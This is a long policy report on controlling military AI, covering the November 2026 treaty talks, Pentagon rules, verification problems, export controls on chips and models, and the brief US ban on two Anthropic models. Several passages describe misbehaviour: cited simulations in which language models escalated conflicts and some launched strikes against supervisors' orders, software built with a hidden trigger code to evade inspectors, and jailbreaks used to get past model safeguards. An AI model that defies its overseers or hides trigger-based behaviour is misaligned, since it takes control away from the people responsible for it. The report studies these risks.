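Matching existing AI capabilities gets cheaper over time, but staying at the frontier gets more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5-fold a year. If that continues, a developer that spends $100 million on a frontier model today would have to spend $4.3 billion on one three years from now. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold a year, someone else could by then match today's model for $100,000.

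The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Sites this large can't be shipped abroad in small parts. A government that can't build one can still rent computing power or pay for access to a model, though the supplier may cut it off and export rules may forbid the sale. Compute also limits how widely an attacker can use a copied model, since a single copy may be enough to attack one company, but attacking thousands at once takes far more chips.

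Integrated sensor networks are at least as hard to copy. Someone who stole the Maven Smart System software would not get the satellites and drones that supply its data, or permission to use that data. Even the Pentagon's services have been slow to share it.

Training staff takes time too. The soldiers who tested Maven learned its weaknesses through years of exercises. An army that downloads a model gets none of that experience. It may still be able to use the model for a crude attack, which doesn't require a sensor network or experienced staff. The Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia needed only a destination, some pictures of the ground and a computer that cost a few hundred dollars.

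## Limits on development: treaty talks, national rules and verification

A state that can build a self-targeting drone around a computer costing a few hundred dollars doesn't need a foreign supplier for the finished weapon, but limits on what states may develop and use would still apply to that state. Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty designed to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Some governments also have their own rules. Most of these talks and rules concern autonomous weapons, although military AI has so far broadened mainly through software that advises people, such as Maven.

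### What a treaty would ban and restrict

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed the best-known version in 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects their users can't adequately understand and predict, and weapons that attack people. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against objects, such as tanks or incoming missiles, within limits on:

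- the types of target
- the length of an operation, the area it covers and the number of attacks
- use where civilians are present
- supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off

A warship could therefore keep a gun that automatically shoots down missiles. A drone that searched a city for men of fighting age would be illegal. So would the swarms that worry Russell, which could let a few people launch a million weapons.

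Supporters of limits call their aim "meaningful human control", but diplomats have not agreed on what that requires. In the ICRC's version, a person must know how the weapon behaves where it will operate and must limit its use enough to foresee the results, but need not approve every shot.

Suppose a group of drones hunts tanks over 2 square kilometres for half an hour, and one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every ten hours. On average, 0.1 civilian vehicles will enter the area during the mission. If the drones mistake 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, the expected number of mistakes is 0.001. If the same drones hunt over 100 square kilometres for a whole day, they will meet about 240 civilian vehicles and mistake two or three for tanks. The software is the same, but the second mission makes civilian deaths likely, and the commander can't know where they will happen.

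Human control also depends on people being able to reject a machine's output. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983, a warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Procedure required Petrov to report the warning to his superiors, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as one reportedly did in Gaza, has little chance to question the system's output in this way.

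A treaty also has to define an autonomous weapon, and international forums use no agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same disagreement in the American debate. A broad definition can cover too much. Critics say the American one could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025).

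A treaty that defines autonomous weapons narrowly can exclude almost all of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise a definition that covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. China proposed a similar definition in 2018. Such a weapon would be a narrow system that became broadly capable by itself, and there is little sign that any army has one. A treaty limited to these weapons would not restrict any of the drones used in Ukraine.

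### The November 2026 conference

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. The convention's binding rules take the form of protocols, and the parties last agreed on a new one in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

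Before the conference, a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The parties kept the two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to a protocol. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, they told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service Jurist. They will decide after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision will also need consensus, so any government that opposes a treaty will have another chance to block one.

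Many states supported a treaty, but the number depends on what they were asked. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a mid-conference count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiations. The resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying that it be binding, which may partly explain the higher number. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

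Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, according to a news summary reproduced in Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Before the conference, the coalition had called any mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources".

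That judgement seems too harsh. Even a non-binding draft would make governments settle on definitions, and states that want a treaty could later take the text to another forum. The delay is still harmful, because Ukraine already aims to put AI on every drone at the front, and rules will be harder to agree on once armies depend on these weapons.

### The dispute over a binding treaty

At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. In earlier rounds, American diplomats argued that better guidance could reduce civilian deaths, so a ban might remove weapons safer than the alternatives. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. It has also insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

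Russia is right that existing law applies. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. But these rules set no limit on how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. The treaty's supporters argue that states wrote the laws of war for human decisions and that automated targeting needs specific limits.

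They also worry about accountability. If a commander releases a drone over a wide area and it attacks a bus hours later, it may be hard to prove in court that the commander intended the attack or should have foreseen it. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction at the conference would leave civilians dangerously exposed. In August the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General renewed a joint call for new rules. Three days after the conference, according to the ICRC, Spoljaric told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

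The public seems to agree with the supporters. Løvold reports that 94% of British respondents in a Future of Life Institute poll supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns on the issue, though, and a general question about control doesn't show whether people would give up a weapon that protects their own soldiers.

States could negotiate an autonomous weapons treaty without the countries that object to one. They did this with landmines after CCW members agreed only to partial restrictions in 1996. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China never did. Trade in the mines almost stopped. But since 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers could restrain many governments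 and discourage some manufacturers, but its members might leave when they felt they most needed the weapons.

### Rules that states already have

Legal review is the closest thing to a worldwide check on new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at what the weapon does and how troops are meant to use it. For an AI weapon, they also need test results from realistic conditions, since its accuracy may fall sharply on new terrain. Only a minority of states are known to review weapons regularly, and they rarely publish the results. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

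The main American rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the ICRC's version of human control, this doesn't require someone to approve each attack. A weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Developers must test it against an enemy who adapts to it.

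Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A second panel of three, two of them the same, must approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons don't need this senior review:

- weapons that attack only targets a person has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against objects such as missiles
- systems that use non-lethal and non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

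The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The directive controls who must approve a weapon and what tests it must pass. It "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", an official said when it was released, according to Breaking Defense.

The 2023 directive may already be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). That ban addresses the Pentagon's fear about Anthropic but does not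 limit weapons.

The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Under the declaration, governments should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, and test systems throughout their life cycles. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text omits this.

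The European Union's AI Act is binding but exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. Because the exemption depends on use, the act applies if an ordinary police force starts using an army's face-recognition system, including the act's restrictions on identifying people live in public places.

### Do these rules cover more than weapons?

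None of these rules is both binding and wide enough to cover all the ways military AI has become broader. The table compares them on decision support, surveillance, cyber tools and updates.

| Rule | Binding? | Decision support | Surveillance | Cyber tools | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty | Undecided | Probably not, if a person approves attacks | No | Probably not | Undecided |
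| Legal review | Yes, for members of the 1977 protocol | Disputed | Rarely | Yes, if they are a means of warfare | New review expected for major changes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Within the Pentagon | No | No | No | New senior review if an autonomous weapon changes substantially |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes | Yes, by armed forces | Probably | Continued testing |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not for military use | Not for military or national security use | Not for military use | Not for military use |

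Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a drone used only for surveillance or a model that breaks into a power company's network.

Under the 2023 text, none of Maven's four stages would clearly have triggered the senior review. Maven wasn't a weapon when it labelled objects in video, and connecting more sensors didn't make it one. Once it could rank weapons and pass on strike orders, a person still selected the target, so the weapons receiving those orders were exempt from the review. Adding Claude changed how staff got information and plans, but the software still didn't choose and attack targets by itself. The review would probably apply if Maven sent targets to weapons without waiting for a person, but by then most of the platform's functions would already be in use.

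CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US Army War College, would extend oversight to any system that meets two conditions. It must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentification or unpredictable escalation, and it must help decide or advise on the use of lethal force, with or without human oversight. Their list of relevant systems includes Maven and Lavender.

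This test fits how military AI has developed much better than a test of full autonomy does. It would also cover a lot of software, perhaps including a chatbot that summarises one intelligence report for a targeting officer. Reviewing every such tool as thoroughly as a missile would be impractical, so officials would need lighter checks for tools with little influence on a strike. The test would still miss mass surveillance that doesn't lead to force and cyberattacks that harm people indirectly.

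### Does an update lead to a new review?

The 2023 directive addresses this fairly well for autonomous weapons. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one also requires review.

The wording of the first approval therefore affects which later changes require a new review. If officials approve a drone for attacking two types of tank in open country, adding trucks to its targets or using it in a town should lead to a new review. If they approve it for "military vehicles in all terrain", those changes might not require one. An army that retrains its target recogniser every week to deal with new camouflage would also have to judge 52 times a year whether the change was substantial. Automated tests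 could handle most of these judgements, and senior officials could step in when accuracy fell or the list of targets grew.

Performance can also get worse over time even without an update, a problem that Simmons-Edler and colleagues call post-deployment drift. The directive partly addresses this by requiring officials to monitor a weapon's surroundings for changes that call for more testing.

These safeguards don't cover a general-purpose model that isn't part of a weapon, such as one that writes summaries for planners, even if a new version gains hacking skills that nobody asked for. The Pentagon's AI principles require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses, so testers could confirm that the summaries are accurate without ever checking whether the model can hack.

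### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

A state that follows the rules will want evidence that its rivals do too. Nuclear treaties are a model for this, because inspectors could sometimes tell a legal weapon from an illegal one by measuring it.

According to Fujimoto and Benz, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Because nuclear warheads give off neutrons, inspectors could identify a missile by holding a detector near it, without opening it. This method kept the Soviet design secret and gave a result that both sides could accept.

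Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Two identical drones can run software that differs by a single setting, which may be enough to make one wait for an operator to confirm a target and the other attack immediately. Even if inspectors read and approve the code, the owner can install another version the same day.

Reading the model's weights would not settle the matter either, because researchers can't yet list everything a large model is able to do. They can sometimes connect patterns inside a network to its behaviour, as OpenAI did with its "toxic persona". Fujimoto and Benz doubt that current methods would convince AI experts in general, let alone rival governments.

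Inspectors could run tests instead, but these have limits. If software misbehaves with probability p in each test, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 tests reveal no violations, inspectors can be 95% confident only that the chance of a violation in each use is below about 0.3%, and even that assumes the tests resemble war. A state that wanted to cheat could make the software behave differently after receiving a secret eight-digit code. Inspectors who tried 1,000 of the 100 million possible codes would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it.

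Fujimoto and Benz add that governments may not be able to predict their own systems. They cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one study, all five models escalated conflicts, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In another study, of 12 newer models, some launched strikes against their supervisor's orders. The researchers conclude that no agreement could realistically be enforced if armies used such models to make decisions.

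The simulations support the conclusion that a government can't credibly promise its software will behave in a certain way if its own tests can't establish this. Broader conclusions go too far, because the models were playing roles in a text simulation and several are now old. States could also agree not to let any model make certain decisions, and they could keep that promise even if they didn't understand the model.

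The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer parallel to limits on military AI than nuclear treaties are. It bans biological weapons but has no formal inspection system after more than 50 years. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between civilian and military work. All three conditions also apply to AI. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, so a ban without verification may restrain only the states that intended to comply.

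### Proposed ways to check

Governments could agree to share some or all of their model weights, code, training data and logs with inspectors. Logs look the most practical. A drone system could record each target and each human approval, then calculate a digital fingerprint of the record. The state would publish only the fingerprint. If another country disputed an attack, the state could show inspectors the full record, and they could recalculate the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would make it harder to invent an approval afterwards. Inspectors still couldn't tell whether the person approving a target had time to think, or detect weapons that the state had kept out of the system.

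Sharing weights carries a greater military risk, because an enemy with a copy of a targeting model could search it for weaknesses, as researchers did with the Go-playing program KataGo. Inspectors could instead test the model on a secure computer that accepted only a fixed set of questions and returned only the agreed results. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that nobody has yet built an inspection system that rival states would all accept.

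They also propose monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI. Large data centres are physical, expensive and hard to hide, so monitoring them is the closest equivalent to counting missiles. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computing power may be a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. This may not hold for narrow weapons, because the software in a Molniya runs on a small computer and takes little computing power to train. Monitoring would be more useful for large general-purpose models. Even then, inspectors would have to tell military training from civilian training in the same building, and any fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models each year as methods improved.

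Another proposal is tamper-resistant safeguards, which make it hard to retrain a model for a forbidden task. These could help if one country supplied a model to another, but they would do less to restrain a state that trains its own models, because it could leave the safeguards out.

Until better tools exist, states can at least share information about how they test weapons, invite observers to exercises, and agree on channels for explaining an accident before the other side retaliates. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals should want one another to keep people in control, because each would be safer facing human officers than software it can't predict.

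A physical inspection could still catch some violations. The drones investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them off after launch. An inspector who found a stockpile of such drones with target-selection software would have good evidence that a rule requiring supervision had been broken. Finding antennas would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because the software could ignore the operator.

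## Controls on the export of chips, models and drones, and on access to them

Export controls don't need the consent of the buyer's government, because they bind the seller. A government can forbid a company to ship a chip, hand over a model or sell a drone, whereas inspectors can examine a stockpile of drones only if the state that owns it lets them in. American rules matter most for AI, since American companies design the leading chips and train the strongest models.

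### How American chip licences work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists controlled items by technical performance and sorts countries by risk. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted country must apply for a licence. Officials may judge the application case by case or start from a presumption of denial. The rules still apply after the item leaves the United States, so a Malaysian company that resells a controlled chip to a Chinese one also needs a licence.

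For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main control on AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has expanded its controls on chip exports to China since October 2022, but it relaxed one of them in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 is one such chip. Exporters must meet certain conditions to qualify for this review. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

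Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also use chips it was not allowed to buy by renting them in a third country such as Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### The rule on rented computing power

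A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Officials will review applications case by case, so they may still approve some.

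The exporter needs a licence only if it knows how the data centre will use the chips, though export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator has to apply for a licence. Centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media.

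"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The largest known data centre has about 2,000 times as much computing power. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones that share work.

The same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

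Its stated reasons are partly military. BIS argues that rented computing power can train and run models that help develop weapons and coordinate cyberattacks.

### Smuggling, substitutes and the compute gap

The case of Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, shows how slow enforcement can be. Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). In November 2026, the treasury secretary was still complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

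Nvidia chip sales to China linked to Megaspeed's former head totaled more than $7 billion, according to a headline carried by The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. At an assumed $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $7 billion would buy 200,000 chips. The headline doesn't show how many of the sales were illegal.

For comparison, the head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. One diversion network might therefore have mattered as much to Chinese AI companies as a year of Huawei's output. Huawei's production may have grown a good deal since.

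Huawei's chips are a real substitute for Nvidia's, but they cost more to run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips could do about 1.7 times as much computation as Nvidia's leading 72-chip system, but used almost four times as much electricity. This matters less in China, which has plenty of power. Supply is a harder limit, because China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

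There is good evidence that the controls have some effect. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI's spending estimates suggest a large gap in compute between Anthropic and its Chinese rivals. But spending depends on investors and customers as well as export rules, so the controls can't explain the whole gap.

The new limit also leaves room for serious work. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.79 million hours of chip time. The chips were H800s, which do as much computation as H100s but exchange data more slowly. On 760 such chips the same training would take

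2,790,000 / 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about five months

A company could therefore train a model like V3 without going over the limit, and could now do so faster with better methods. Training a 2026 frontier model within the limit would take far too long.

A Chinese company could also avoid detection by renting through a front company with no visible Chinese parent, or by using several unconnected data centres and staying under the limit at each. A large training run is difficult to split between distant sites, but copies of a finished model can easily run at separate sites, each answering different questions. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than use.

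### Why the chips in drones escape

A computer that guides a drone is far too weak to fall under these controls. Nvidia's Jetson Orin family has been found in Russian drones, and a mid-range model has a TPP of roughly 400, less than a tenth of the level at which the main chip control starts. Reaching the limit in the remote-access rule would take about 30,000 such computers.

BIS could lower its thresholds, but its controls would then cover the computers in factory robots, cameras and many ordinary products. Separate American sanctions already ban sales of Jetsons to Russia, but smugglers still get them through. Jetsons are much easier to hide than a large data centre.

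The controls don't stop a developer from training the drone's software either, since the training needs only a few chips, which are legal to buy almost anywhere.

### Model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also tried to control the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" to the list of controlled items. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted open-weight models. A company would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to many countries, even to its own data centres.

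The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the list entry for model weights, and no entry on the American control list now names them.

BIS can still act against one company at a time by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. The department used one for AI models in June 2026.

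Export controls don't help once a developer publishes a model's weights. American rules generally exempt published software, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer no longer controls the copies. Export law could at most discourage an American company from publishing, and it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

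### Protecting weights from theft

A licence requirement also doesn't prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, described 38 ways to steal a model and proposed five security levels. Each level should probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of those attackers |
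|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber forces | 100 experts, $10 million and a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, $1 billion and several years |

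The middle levels depend mostly on limiting access. A company keeps fewer copies of the weights, lets fewer employees reach them, monitors what those employees do, and pays outsiders to try to steal the weights. The fifth level requires isolated networks and specially secured hardware. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach it and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

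A company can make its model harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its secure network, because the model's file is so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice. The slower rate still allows the model to send customers roughly 250,000 fragments of text a second. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025.

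The levels are voluntary, and a company that claims to have reached one may be wrong. They also don't protect against distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

### Access in stages

A developer that does not release a model's weights can choose who uses the model first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) lists Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the users. The programme, called Project Glasswing, seems to have grown from roughly 50 organisations to 200 by June (A&O Shearman, *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).

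A company can check a few hundred organisations, but a product with millions of users needs automatic safeguards. People get past these safeguards with techniques called jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to help with one kind of request, and universal ones, which get it to help with a wide range of hacking tasks. When it released its Fable 5 model to the public, it said that it could not rule out either kind and aimed to make universal ones hard to find. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

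Identity checks can't prevent all misuse. An attacker can steal an approved user's account or work for an approved company, and a checked user can still lie about the purpose of a request, as the Chinese group that used Claude Code did. Defenders and attackers also make many of the same requests. For example, a person who asks a model to find flaws in a program may be its owner or someone planning to attack it.

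### The 18-day ban on two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

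The letter was meant to bar foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. A company that receives such an order at 5:21 in the afternoon, as Anthropic did, cannot rely on an identity check it has not already built.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because officials had heard of a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The company said the jailbreak had been used to find only minor, already known weaknesses, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. If that description is right, the ban kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the concern, and the government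 did not explain it in the letter.

The Commerce Department first relaxed the ban for a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the rest on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The ban's legality is doubtful. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights, design or source code, so the company has released none of them. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence services in certain countries, but it covered foreigners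 from all countries.

The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible, meaning that users can copy a model by asking it questions. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the finished program, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export. The essay's reading of the existing rules seems the better one, although they predate models that can be copied this way. The November rule on computing power has a stronger legal basis because it attaches the licence to physical chips. The government lifted the ban a week after a lawsuit challenged it on 23 June.

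### Government review before release

Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Pillsbury. A clause in the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks had pushed for this clause.

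Critics say the reviews are voluntary in name only. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still switched off, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a general release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could ignore such a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank regularly opposes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

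It is hard to judge how well the reviews work because the government kept the detailed framework secret after finishing it in August. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers.

The framework exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is worrying because the cost of a given capability falls every year and nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published, although the exemption does protect small developers and cheaper models are less likely to be dangerous. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want government testers to develop separate tests for open models now, on the assumption that attackers will remove the built-in safeguards. They fear that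 officials will otherwise panic and ban such releases.

### Drones and missile rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime, the main international agreement on exports of large drones, dates from 1987 and was designed for missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. It has 35 members, including the United States, Russia, Turkey and Ukraine. It has no inspectors or courts, and each member applies the shared guidelines through its own export laws.

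The strictest guidelines cover any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should almost always refuse to export these. A drone that can fly 300 km with a smaller load falls into a second category, where members judge each sale individually. Many components are also in the second category.

The American Reaper, which carries well over a tonne, belongs in the first category. A Shahed-136, with a warhead of around 50 kg and a range of more than 1,000 km, belongs in the second. The Hornet used by Ukraine's Azov Corps has a range of up to 200 km, so it falls below both limits, as do the Molniya and the Kargu-2. Neither limit depends on the drone's software, so the guidelines treat a drone that selects its own targets the same way as one with a pilot.

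The regime has slowed its members' sales of large drones, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from China, which is not a member, when the United States would not sell them. American governments concluded that they were losing customers and influence without doing much to stop the spread of drones. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as if they were in the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large drones as it does exports of crewed aircraft, not missiles.

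That change makes sense for a Reaper, which is more like an aeroplane than a missile because it takes off from a runway and returns. It also removes a reason for other members to restrain their own exports. Either way, the regime restricts what its members sell, not what they buy or produce. Iran isn't a member, so it could sell Shaheds to Russia, a member that now builds its own.

### Intrusion software

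The Wassenaar Arrangement is a similar agreement on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include Russia and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. They agree on a control list by consensus and apply it through national law. The list includes drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, whatever their payload, so it covers some weapons that the missile regime does not.

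In 2013 the members added controls on tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or run outside commands. They were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The control covers systems specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, but not the software itself. One such system is the console from which a police force operates spyware on a suspect's phone.

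Security researchers objected when the United States proposed its version in 2015. They routinely send one another working attacks to get flaws fixed, and they feared they would need a licence for each message. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

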